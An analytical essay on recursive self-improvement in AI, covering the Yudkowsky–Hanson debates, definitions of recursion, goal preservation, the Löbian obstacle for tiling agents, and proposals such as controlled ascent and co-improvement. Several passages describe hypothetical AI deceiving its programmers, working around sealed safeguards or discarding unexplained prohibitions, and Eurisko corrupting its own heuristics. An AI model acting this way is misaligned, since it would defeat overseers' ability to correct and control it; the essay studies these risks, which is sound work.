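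The part about neurons establishes a real difference, because an AI with access to its own code and hardware could make the equivalent changes. The part about firmware is an inference, which Yudkowsky acknowledges when he talks of a bet. He had no example of anyone improving a mind's firmware, and having access to a mechanism doesn't guarantee understanding it well enough to improve it.

The letter to Baum also shows how far Yudkowsky had moved since 2002. The passage he sent to Goertzel that year had described both human evolution and the growth of culture as "roughly exponential", a claim he had since given up. He had also stopped using "complexity" to explain intelligence, for the same reason that he disowned "synergetically". He now thought that calling intelligence a complex or emergent product of neurons was no more help in predicting anything than calling it a magical product. He still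 considered the mistake useful, because believing that intelligence was complex had driven him to read widely.

None of these changes removes the distinction, because it does not depend on a particular growth rate. A more important change is that Yudkowsky first stated that a seed AI is strongly self-improving, but later said only that he thought such minds should be possible. The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement could be clear even if nothing is strongly self-improving.

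### Engelbart's tools

Two years later, in *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) considered an imaginary company that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them further, and advances so fast that it can take over the world. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect. He then led a skilled team that built the tools he had in mind, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

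Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computers, and he knew in detail what the tools would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few important insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, to succeed where a company using its own tools to improve them would fail.

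Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of further neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. If *k* is 0.9994, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.0006, the reaction grows. He used *k* loosely for the further improvements each improvement leads to.

His simplest illustration was a variation on the optimizing compiler. Suppose a compiler usually runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. If it makes itself 20 per cent faster, it can find a few more in the same time. On generous assumptions, the next version is 24 per cent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 per cent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2 and the total gain never exceeds 25 per cent.

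Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had the same weakness because they helped with the visible part of intellectual work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and the tools did not improve the parts of the brain that do this. If Engelbart overestimated the share of the work spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would really be 2 per cent. Yudkowsky said things would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

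He also thought that Engelbart's team produced too little of the technology it used. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it depends on, making its own work 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by half a per cent. The other 99 per cent comes from chip makers, programmers and others whom the team's tools do not help.

All these figures were illustrative. Yudkowsky had suggested that computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than they were in 1950, which Hanson found implausible. Yudkowsky answered that he was interested only in gains that people reinvest in making better tools, which most office work does not produce. He doubted that computer science would be much less advanced without the mouse.

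His point about dependence on outsiders would apply even to an AI that could rewrite all its own code, if it still relied on the rest of the world for chips, electricity and research. Yudkowsky answered that a tool that was itself a mind might take over more and more of that outside work. Engelbart's failure is therefore evidence against expecting much from a small team with better tools, but it is weaker evidence about a case where the tool does the inventing.

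### Are people already doing it?

Many people told Yudkowsky that humanity had long been improving itself. He replied by dividing the causes of an achievement such as a bridge into five levels. The lowest is the object level, which is the bridge itself. The next two are knowledge, such as how gravity works, and metaknowledge, such as the scientific method. The fourth, the cognitive level, is the brain's own algorithms. The fifth, the metacognitive level, is whatever built those algorithms, which for humans was natural selection. A change at a higher level has larger effects because it spreads through all the levels below.

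When people invent agriculture or science, they change the lower three levels. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories. The task looks like any other object-level problem, but by solving it the AI redesigns its own cognition, so its object level and metacognitive level become the same. Yudkowsky thought people should at least admit that this differs from inventing farming before arguing about whether the two would turn out similarly in practice.

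This is his best argument that the distinction is a difference in kind, and it improves on LOGI by treating methods of thinking as a separate level. He could now accept Baum's point that science is more than additional facts, and he wrote that discoveries such as science and professional specialisation had changed the pace of progress. He also described the growth of knowledge as exponential again, but withdrew the claim in a postscript, saying he was not sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history.

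Hanson doubted that the new loop deserved special treatment. He pointed out that many important innovations had let people change things they previously had to accept, and each made further growth easier. He asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Anything new can look unprecedented or familiar depending on which features one focuses on, and he wanted a reason to think that Yudkowsky had picked the ones that matter for growth.

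The computer industry was the hardest case to classify. Tim Tyler, a regular participant in these discussions, argued that Moore's Law was already recursive because chip designers use computers to design faster chips. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which Yudkowsky took to be 18 months. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers either had to work with computers from 1998 or were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. If chip design depended strongly on the designers' computers, progress would slow drastically in the first case and speed up drastically in the second. Yudkowsky expected the doubling time to change by about a month either way.

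Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and he invited people who had worked there to correct him. The test is still useful because it replaces an argument about the word "recursive" with a question about cause and effect. The answer can also change over time. If software took over most of chip design, slower computers would delay progress by much more than a month.

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers and everyone else were themselves programs running on the chips they made. In the ordinary world, computer speed *s* grows exponentially with time, or *s* = e^*t* in convenient units. In the imagined world, it grows exponentially with the time that the engineers experience, *y*, and faster chips make them experience more time per calendar year:

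d*y*/d*t* = *s* = e^*y*

The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months of calendar time and the third four and a half. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky noted that this is physically impossible and that the scenario was unrealistic in other ways. But the scenario easily passes his test, because giving these engineers chips from six doublings in the future would make progress 64 times faster.

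Hanson complained that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also thought Yudkowsky was using two definitions of recursion. Under the first, recursion is a particular mathematical change to a growth equation, which a process either has or lacks, so it makes no sense to call Engelbart "not recursive enough". Under the second, recursion is a loop in which one factor helps another to grow. The question is then how much it helps, and Yudkowsky had not said where a "fractional" influence ends and a "tremendous" one begins.

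Yudkowsky answered that recursion describes how one version of a system differs from another, not a property that a single system has or lacks. He had already allowed for degrees of recursion in a story about a man who invests his income. If the man buys a single bond and spends the interest, he creates no lasting loop. If he reinvests 0.1 per cent of all his income, he creates a loop so weak that its effects take a long time to appear. If he reinvests 80 per cent of the interest on bonds that pay 5 per cent, his money grows by 4 per cent a year. The weak and strong loops differ only in their numbers, so Hanson was right that Yudkowsky had no principled place to draw the line between them.

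### What stays fixed

One way to compare these cases is to ask which part of the improver stays the same in each, and separately, how much each improvement helps with the next.

| Case | What changes | What stays fixed | How much improvements help with further ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, including some that affect which variants arise | Selection of whole organisms, without foresight | Somewhat |
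| Human culture | Knowledge and methods of thinking | The brain's circuitry | A great deal, over centuries |
| Engelbart's team | Writing and computing tools | The engineers' brains and their outside suppliers | Very little |
| Chip designers in 2008 | The computers they use | The designers' brains | Little, by Yudkowsky's guess |
| Engineers running on their own chips | The speed at which they think | The design of their minds | Enormously, until they meet a physical limit |
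| Baum's modules | The modules, including any that write modules | The auctioneer | It depends on the modules |
| AI that rewrites its own algorithms | Potentially every part | Possibly nothing | Unknown |

Whether a system can change its own design is a separate question from whether each improvement helps it make the next. Engineers whose minds ran on the chips they designed would find each improvement enormously helpful in making the next, even if they never altered the design of their minds. Lenat's Eurisko could modify even the heuristics that modified its other heuristics, and Yudkowsky called it "more recursive than either humans or natural selection". But its changes did not lead to enough further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat helped prune its heuristics.

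LOGI's line is therefore best understood as separating processes that can change the main source of their own discoveries from processes that cannot. Some cases, such as sexual reproduction, fall in between, but a person who cannot alter her neurons and an AI that can rewrite its learning algorithm are clearly on different sides. The line does not depend on how much a process gains from each improvement, which is a matter of degree.

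### Can anyone define "recursive" exactly?

The doubt about definitions remains. *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post, says the phrase is one of several AI terms that sound technical but have no technical definition. An idea can be coherent without an agreed definition, and people can tell many of the cases above apart without one, but the lack of a definition makes the cases hard to rank.

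In programming, a recursive function is one that calls itself. For example, a function can calculate 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by multiplying 5 by the result of applying the same function to 4. An AI that rewrites its own code need not contain any such function, so calling its self-improvement "recursive" is partly a metaphor. The comparison is still useful because two functions can form a loop by calling each other, even if neither calls itself. Similarly, two AIs that cannot modify themselves could improve each other. The pair would then be self-improving, even though neither AI is self-improving on its own.

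A ranking by reach, meaning which parts of itself a program can change, has a similar difficulty. The lowest level would be a program that can change only its stored facts, the next one that can add new rules, and the highest one that can rewrite the logic by which it applies its rules. But many programs store their goals and methods as data, and some programming languages treat code and data alike. Such a program could transform its behaviour without changing what its programmers regard as its code.

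Measuring how much a system slows down when it imitates a redesigned version of itself avoids this problem. Almost any system can do this, as Szegedy's objection to Goertzel implied, but it may do it very slowly. A program that can write and run machine code loses no speed. A person following the same instructions with pencil and paper is many orders of magnitude slower than a computer. The slowdown measures how freely a system can change itself, but not whether it can find a change worth making, so even a stupid program would get a perfect score if it had full access to its machine code.

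Matt Mahoney, another member of SL4, looked for the boundary elsewhere. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and survive according to a test they did not choose. He also ruled out agents that receive outside information about how to improve, because agents had to work this out for themselves. A follow-up message in the discussion defined this as a parent having sole authority to judge the fitness of its children, though events beyond the parent's control might still kill a child.

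Under this standard, it matters who judges an improvement but not how deep the change is. Baum's system would probably fail it because a fixed top level decides which modules to keep, although by Yudkowsky's reasoning the system could be strongly self-improving. Mahoney's requirement also creates a new problem, because a parent that chooses its own test can choose a bad one, such as rewarding children for agreeing with it. Its descendants could then keep getting better at the test without becoming more intelligent.

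## Why might the strong form be safer, if it could be had?

Yudkowsky's early writings contain reasons to think strong self-improvement might be the safer way to reach advanced AI, though he does not seem to have made that claim outright. It looks dangerous because a parent AI that chooses a bad test for its children may also pass on bad goals. But in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that an AI that understands itself can protect its goals better than blind evolution can. He also gave reasons why a careful project should finish before careless ones. In 2006 he added that an AI might be able to prove its own changes correct. The case for the strong form is reconstructed from these arguments, which don't all compare it with the same alternative.

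### Checking changes against goals

Yudkowsky expected blind evolution to destroy any feature of an AI that the test does not reward. His example was a chess tournament in which programmers copy an AI many times, change the copies at random and keep the ones that play best. If the original AI cared about people, a random change that removed this concern would not lower a copy's score at chess, and might raise it by freeing computing power. With enough computing power, such as 10^25 operations per second, he thought the tournament might even produce a superintelligence, but probably not a Friendly one.

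A seed AI could predict what a change to itself would do before making it. It would reject a change that let it plan faster by no longer checking whether its plans hurt anyone, because it doesn't want people to get hurt. Yudkowsky (2006) compared this to refusing a pill that would make him enjoy murder. He could take the pill, but he has a reason not to, because he now prefers that people not die. Similarly, being able to rewrite its goals does not give an AI a motive to do so.

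In 2001 he had gone further, writing that if an AI wants to be Friendly and its goals are consistent, "each improvement in intelligence makes Friendliness stronger." A more intelligent AI would foresee more of a change's side effects. But he thought greater intelligence would weaken rules that programmers impose without giving the AI a reason to accept them. If programmers replaced a fast sorting routine with a slow one, a mature seed AI would notice and change it back, and it would treat an unexplained prohibition the same way. A safeguard could therefore survive many rewrites only if the AI accepted the reason for it.

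Yudkowsky thought a young Friendly AI would see the point of quite a few precautions. If programmers asked it to judge another new, untested AI, it would recommend precautions, so it should recommend the same ones for itself. He suggested, for example, a "flight recorder", which would copy the AI's thoughts in readable form to storage the AI could not alter. If the AI's goals later went wrong and it decided to deceive the programmers, they would have a record of that decision before it could act on it.

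All this assumes that the AI already has good goals and can tell which changes threaten them. A young AI is bad at predicting the effects of its changes. Yudkowsky's remedy was that it should leave alone anything that refers explicitly to its goal system until it can predict the results of a change in detail. This rule would block a change that deletes the words "protect people", but it could miss a change to the way the AI recognises a person, which might matter just as much.

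Lenat's Eurisko had already shown how a self-modifying program can corrupt its own standards. One of the heuristics it invented quickly reached almost the highest possible value, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard, so the team sealed off a small part that the rest could not modify. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

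Yudkowsky called this the oldest problem in Friendly AI. He thought Lenat's seal would work for a young AI but not for one able to rewrite everything, and he expected a moderately mature AI to recognise such changes as bad. Eurisko understood very little of what it was doing, so its failures don't refute him. But they are the only evidence he had from a real self-modifying program, and in that program the standards went wrong before any understanding developed.

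He also conceded that evolution need not be entirely blind. Programmers could test the copies for Friendliness as well as chess, or an AI that was already Friendly could run the tournament and screen each mutation first. He expected most harmful mutations to be easy to spot, with fewer and fewer at each greater level of difficulty. But he doubted whether any set of tests could cover as many situations as the real world does.

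The advantage therefore comes from foresight, which human programmers also have when they understand a system. They can make deliberate changes to an AI that never modifies itself. The argument shows that strong self-improvement might be safer than blind search, but not that it is safer than careful engineering by people.

An AI that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. Yudkowsky saw this and listed the protection of current top-level goals among the tendencies a designer should avoid. He wanted the AI to treat what its programmers told it as evidence about what is Friendly, and to recognize that this evidence might be wrong. If they had defined harm too narrowly, the AI would then welcome a correction instead of defending the old definition. Such an AI is harder to build than one with fixed goals, because it must keep wanting to find the right goals while its goals change.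 An AI that starts with bad goals and isn't open to correction could use the same foresight to protect them.

### Proof

Even careful checking leaves some chance of error, and a self-improving AI takes that chance again with every rewrite. On a mailing list run by the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, Matt Mahoney pointed out that the programmers must get Friendliness right, and so must each AI in the chain when it builds a more powerful one. Wilson, who directed research at Bitphase AI, agreed that compounding uncertainty would quickly make a theory of Friendliness useless during a takeoff. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of leaving an AI's goals intact, and nothing repairs the damage, the chance that the goals survive a hundred rewrites is about 37 per cent.

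Wilson preferred provable Friendliness, "if it's available". Yudkowsky had explained the attraction in his 2006 chapter with an example from computer hardware. A chip might have 155 million transistors, and its maker cannot patch it after it is sold, so engineers formally prove that the design is valid. They guide the proof and a computer verifies it. Such a proof is as reliable at ten billion steps as at ten, whereas a person checking ten billion steps would certainly miss something.

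People could not check a proof that long, and the theorem-proving programs of 2006 could not find one for a whole chip unaided, because the number of possibilities to search grows too fast. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might be able to do both, inventing a large new design as a person does and verifying every step as a computer does. People might then be able to know that its goals would stay stable through a very large number of changes.

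In the same chapter he described the alternative he feared, in which researchers assemble an AI from algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding the combination, and believe on vague grounds that it will be friendly. He preferred the approach of civil engineers, who can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry 30 tons but can design a particular bridge that will. Mathematicians have shown that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, but designers can still limit themselves to programs they understand.

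The comparison with chips leaves out the hardest part, which is defining the goal exactly. Engineers can define multiplication and then prove that a circuit multiplies, but nobody has an exact definition of what is good for humanity. A proof establishes only that a program matches a description, so if the description is wrong, the AI will carry the error through every rewrite. The results of an AI's actions in the world also depend on facts that no proof about its code can establish, such as how people will respond to it.

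Wilson allowed for a compromise if complete proof was impossibly difficult. Designers could prove some limits on what the AI might do, then estimate the probability that it would stay Friendly within them. He thought this better than having no proof, but the estimated part would still be subject to compounding error. "Alas, Seed AI is inherently risky," he wrote, and people could only compare levels of risk.

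### The Löbian obstacle

Even if someone found an exact description of safe behaviour, an AI that relies on proof would still face a problem in logic, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it builds successors that share its important properties, much as identical tiles cover a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent in a purely logical setting trusts its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

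Imagine an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It constructs its proofs in a formal system *T*, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. The agent is considering whether to replace itself with a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. The replacement seems obviously acceptable, and the agent would like to reason as follows:

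1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that it is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by examining the successor's code. It can't avoid line 2 by predicting and checking each of the successor's actions, because the successor is faster and will think of things that the agent hasn't. So it needs to know in general that the proofs are trustworthy. But the agent has only *T* to reason with, and *T* can't prove line 2 about itself unless *T* is inconsistent.

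The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Line 2 then amounts to □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, or "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Löb showed that if *T* proves □*P* → *P* for some statement *P*, then *T* also proves *P*. If *T* proved □*P* → *P* for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and the claim that every action is safe. An agent that relied on *T* would then have no protection.

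The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can construct by giving sentences code numbers. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", and assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

1. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* can also verify that it does so. Since *L* says that *P* follows from this, *T* can go on to prove *P*. All of this reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside *T*, so *T* proves □*L* → □*P*.
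2. By assumption, *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Putting the two together, *T* proves □*L* → *P*.
3. But □*L* → *P* is just what *L* says, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* can verify that proof, which gives □*L*. From □*L* and step 2, *T* proves *P*.

The successor could still be safe despite the obstacle, and its programmers might have excellent reasons to believe that *T* is sound. But an agent that acts only on proofs in *T* can't use those reasons, so it can't approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It would have to turn down useful improvements or adopt a looser rule.

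### Ways around the obstacle

One way to loosen the rule is to add an axiom. An agent that uses *T* together with the axiom "*T* is sound" can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. The successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can approve only something weaker still. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, will run out after a hundred replacements. Each successor would be logically weaker than the agent it replaced, even though it was supposed to be more intelligent.

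A commenter on the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that the agent could instead require every successor to follow the same proof rule and pass it on, without proving that the rule leads to safety. This avoids line 2, but the commenter asked whether it gave up too much, since no generation could ever improve its basic logic. The agents would also be following the rule because their ancestors did, so they would have no reason to look for flaws in it.

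Other attempts try to let each generation trust the next as much as itself, which can lead to a paradox of procrastination. Suppose an agent must press a button, but can do so at any time. It can leave the job to its successor if it trusts the successor to get the button pressed, and the successor can reason the same way about its own successor. No generation ever presses the button, even though each has what looks like a good proof that someone will.

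A more promising approach is to study agents that reason with probabilities. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he did not show that they tile. The paper sketches tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the research project, presents the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another. These results are about idealised agents, and nobody can yet use them to certify a change to a real program.

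An agent that settles for high probability also faces Wilson's problem again. For its goals to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, each rewrite must have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of damaging them, if errors are independent and permanent. Errors might not be permanent, since a more intelligent successor might find and repair them. But it would judge the repair by its current goals, which the error may have changed.

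Goertzel tried to combine stable goals with radical self-improvement in GOLEM, a design he published in 2014. It builds on an arrangement he had described on SL4, in which a metaprogram selects the program that runs the system. An outer structure, parts of which stay fixed, evaluates proposed replacements for that program by how well they would serve the system's original goals. He argued informally, without a proof, that such a system might keep its goals while becoming far more intelligent.

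Like Baum's system with its fixed auctioneer, GOLEM could still count as strongly self-improving, because the component that searches for improvements can itself improve. Designers might therefore be able to prevent an AI from changing the part that protects its goals without giving up the strong form. Yudkowsky's objection to Lenat's seal applies here too, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a way around any part it is not supposed to change. A fixed judge may also have faults that matter only once the system is much more intelligent than its designers.

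### Finishing first

In 2001 Yudkowsky also wanted a careful project to build a seed AI soon because he expected growing computing power to make AI easier to create but not easier to make Friendly. With one computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a worldwide network a million times as powerful, someone might even create an AI by accident. Each year of waiting would make the job easier for careless people. He also thought a Friendly AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

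Strong self-improvement matters to this argument because a seed AI would do some of the work, which could help a project finish early. Yudkowsky did not expect Friendliness to add much work. He estimated that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as much programming effort on the rest of the AI, so differences in funding and talent would matter more. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that blind evolution worked as well as design. In that world, Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

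But a seed AI would speed up careless projects just as much, so strong self-improvement helps only if the careful project is ahead when it begins. Even then, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, any pause for safety would have to be short compared with the project's lead. A project two months ahead could not spend a year checking its AI's goals.

Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at a company called Recursive, makes a similar case today. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He adds that recursive self-improvement could itself make AI development safer. His argument from inevitability depends on the forecast being right, and each capable researcher who acts on the forecast makes it more likely to come true. Nearly everyone in such a race can also believe that their own project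 is the careful one.

### No second chance

Most engineers learn from failures, but in a hard takeoff lasting only a few hours, an AI's programmers might have no time to notice a mistake in its goals, let alone correct it. Yudkowsky therefore told designers to assume they must "get it right the first time", with no unrecoverable errors in the first version to pass the human level.

Yudkowsky worried that an AI might be able to take off before its goals were ready. It could do so as soon as it had enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its code, and neither depends on how much it has learned about Friendliness. If the AI reached that point too early, he wanted it to agree to a "controlled ascent", a temporary delay while the programmers caught up. He admitted that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during the delay.

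Yudkowsky suggested an automatic version for a primitive system that could not understand the reasons for a delay. If the system normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day, a counter could alert the programmers, save the system and shut it down once it made 50,000 within 24 hours. The counter would have to check after each improvement, because a fast system might improve a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky knew that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, but he recommended it anyway because it would take little effort.

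Yudkowsky later gave more weight to the danger. In the 2006 chapter, he called an extremely fast rise in intelligence one of the most critical points about AI, and recursive self-improvement the obvious reason to expect it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during his debate with Hanson two years later, he said that an AI eventually becomes able to improve itself "(sustainably, strongly)", and that a cascade of improvements then overwhelms the earlier trends in its growth.

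Yudkowsky had not contradicted himself, since an AI could be good at preserving its goals and still improve too fast for people to correct them. Its foresight would make failure less likely, but any failure would be harder to reverse at that speed. A process that seldom fails but can't be stopped is not obviously safer than one that fails often while people can still intervene. The comparison would change if strong self-improvement turned out to be slow, which its definition allows.

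### Slower roads

Alexey Turchin came close to reversing Yudkowsky's argument. In *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, he suggests that an AI may prefer slow, low-level, evolutionary changes because they are more likely to keep its goals stable and less likely to make it halt, for instance by stopping it from working. He appears to use "evolutionary" to mean gradual, not random, so his claim does not conflict with Yudkowsky's point about blind mutation. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, the longer version, covers faster hardware and ordinary learning before code rewriting and changes to the goal system.

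An AI that moves to faster chips has probably kept its goals, but one that redesigns how it forms concepts may be unable to tell whether its goals have changed. Turchin's preference is therefore reasonable for any single change. It is less clearly reasonable for a long series, because small changes can add up to a large one that no single check would reveal. He also argues that small optimizations on many levels, combined with learning, could produce a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion. If he is right, people could get much of what they want from a seed AI without the risk of building one.

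In a 2025 paper, the AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster recommended another gradual approach, called "co-improvement". They regard AI that improves itself without people as dangerous and possibly a long way off. They propose instead to make AI better at doing AI research with human researchers, from finding ideas to running experiments, so that both become more capable. They expect this to be faster as well as safer.

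The proposal resembles the stages in LOGI where the programmers still make most of the progress, except that Weston and Foerster would deliberately keep people involved. This would give people a chance to notice when the AI's goals start to change. The proposal is weak if the AI's share of the work becomes much more valuable than theirs, because a laboratory could then move faster by leaving people out, and its competitors would be tempted to do the same. Weston and Foerster argue for a direction of research, and their prediction that it would be faster and safer still needs testing.

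### Would an AI want to improve itself?

So far the choice has belonged to people, but a capable AI might have its own view. Omohundro (2008) expected AI systems to want to improve themselves, because a more capable system is better at achieving almost any goal. He thought outside attempts to prevent self-improvement would lead to an arms race of measures and countermeasures. Designers could give an AI a revulsion to changing its machine code, but it could still make other changes that would help it achieve its goals. Omohundro did not expect an AI to accept every possible change, because many would be bad by its own standards.

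Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues from similar premises for a very different conclusion, that an AI may prefer not to create an improved version of itself. People fear that a more capable AI might not share their goals, and an AI has the same reason to fear its successor if it can't be sure that the successor would share its own.

In Salib's account, the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger from a misaligned AI, and aligning an improved one. An AI that can improve itself but can't see the danger may go ahead recklessly. One that sees the danger but can't yet align a successor will hold back. One with all three abilities will go ahead because its successor poses no threat to it. Salib argues that the safer sequences are much more likely than the dangerous ones.

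Even if an AI chose not to redesign its own mind, its developers could train a successor without its agreement. The AI might also accept improvements that Turchin thinks preserve goals, such as faster hardware, and become much more powerful that way. And Salib's argument applies only to an AI that cares about keeping its goals.

If Salib is right, though, the difficulty of preserving goals has a benefit that Yudkowsky's early plans did not account for. An AI with bad goals would face the same difficulty as a Friendly one, and might therefore choose not to rewrite itself. A method that reliably preserved goals through any number of rewrites would help a Friendly AI stay Friendly, but it would also remove that reason for an AI with bad goals to hold back.

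## Could a program improve its own intelligence at all?

Some program could surely improve itself in the least demanding sense. If a program wasted half its time running an empty loop, it might find the loop, delete it, and then look for its next change twice as fast. Whether a program can make itself more intelligent is a harder question, and some critics have thought they could prove that it can't.

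Many of their arguments appear in a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He wrote that nobody knew of any working software of this kind or had proved that it was possible. Some of the obstacles he listed, such as the physical limits of computers, affect only how far improvement could go. Others, if they held, would rule out even the first step. Yudkowsky had explained in LOGI why he expected that step to be possible.

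### LOGI's argument

Yudkowsky thought it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to say that people could bring an AI to human level, but that the AI could never learn to improve its own code. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build an AI and improve it until it has roughly human-equivalent general intelligence.
2. Improving the AI's code is then a programming problem that people have solved.
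3. A human-equivalent AI can solve the problems that people can solve.
4. Therefore, the AI can improve its own code.

LOGI assumes that people can build such an AI. Yudkowsky granted that some barrier might prevent any human design from specifying a thinking being, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can do so. He doubted it, and pointed out that evolution had produced general intelligence without being intelligent itself. This shows that intelligence can exist in matter, but not that people can find a design for it. Someone who rejects LOGI's assumption, though, is doubting human-level AI in general rather than self-improvement in particular.

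The claim that people have already solved the problem is weaker than it looks. Suppose programmers brought an AI to human level by making 500 improvements. An AI that could repeat all 500 would still only be at human level. To go further, it would need a 501st, which nobody has found. Yudkowsky's separate answer was that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the limits of intelligence lay exactly at the level of the first species able to write programs. This is a good reason to expect that better designs exist, but a weaker reason to expect a human-level designer to find one, because it would not be a coincidence if designers ran out of ideas near their own level.

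"Human-equivalent" is also ambiguous. Hundreds of people might build an AI, using tools and research from thousands more, while the AI might match only one of them. If 200 equally productive programmers found one improvement a week between them, a single AI of the same ability would need almost four years to find one. Some improvements might also need a combination of expertise that no single person has. LOGI suggests that an AI could close the gap by adding hardware, running faster than a person, or sharing its thoughts and skills directly with other AIs. These advantages depend on the available computing power, but even without them the AI might eventually find an improvement, as individual programmers do.

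Yampolskiy objected that people already have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. LOGI's AI would be better placed because people would have written its code and could explain it. The objection is more serious for a neural network, whose weights nobody wrote. But people do write the program that trains the network, and an AI that could write such programs as well as they can might train a better successor without understanding its own weights or its successor's.

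### A sense for code

An AI might also be better at this work than its programmers. An optimizing compiler already does one small part of the job better than people, who are slower and get bored. Yudkowsky expected a much larger advantage from a sensory modality for code, which he called a "codic cortex" in his earlier writings.

LOGI suggests that this modality could interpret a simple language for teaching the AI basic concepts, the languages its thought processes use, the language of its source code, and its hardware's machine code.

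For example, a program can keep a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item first, in a single block of memory or in scattered pieces that point to one another. The code for the two versions looks quite different, so a programmer has to work out that they do the same job. An AI with the right modality might see this at once, as people recognise the same chair from two angles.

Yudkowsky's evidence was that human programs are fragile, which he blamed on people having to write them without any such sense. This suggests that a better programmer is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build the modality. Language models have since learned to program from existing code without a purpose-built modality, so an AI may not need one. Skill at programming would not be enough either, because an AI might understand every line of its code and still not know which new algorithm would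 make it more intelligent.

### Can a program understand itself?

One argument in Yampolskiy is that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the results. Any memory it added would become part of the system and need modelling too, so the task would never end. Yudkowsky once made a similar argument, writing that a mind cannot perfectly describe itself because the part that observes is always smaller than the whole. Hal Finney replied in November 2000 that the same reasoning seemed to prove that no machine could copy itself.

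Finney's doubt was justified. *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front. The robot stands before a mirror and copies its own program onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot can have a complete low-level description of itself without an endless series of models within models. An ordinary program can do much the same by reading its own source file.

Predicting itself is harder, since a program often has no faster way to find out what it will conclude than to reach the conclusion. But it doesn't need to predict all its future thoughts to improve its memory search. Yampolskiy also suggested that any system complex enough to improve itself might be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand its own brain. This may be true of some systems, but he didn't prove that it is true of all. A system that can't understand itself as a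 whole may still understand one part well enough to replace it.

### Rice's theorem

Before an AI adopts a rewrite of its own program, it needs some assurance that the new program will behave as it wants. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no method can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

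Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program adds two numbers correctly. For any program *P*, we could write a program *Q* that runs *P*, ignores its result, and then adds the two numbers. *Q* adds correctly if *P* eventually stops, but never reaches the addition if *P* runs forever. So we could find out whether *P* stops by running the checker on *Q*. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. The same reasoning rules out a checker that could tell whether any given program is very intelligent.

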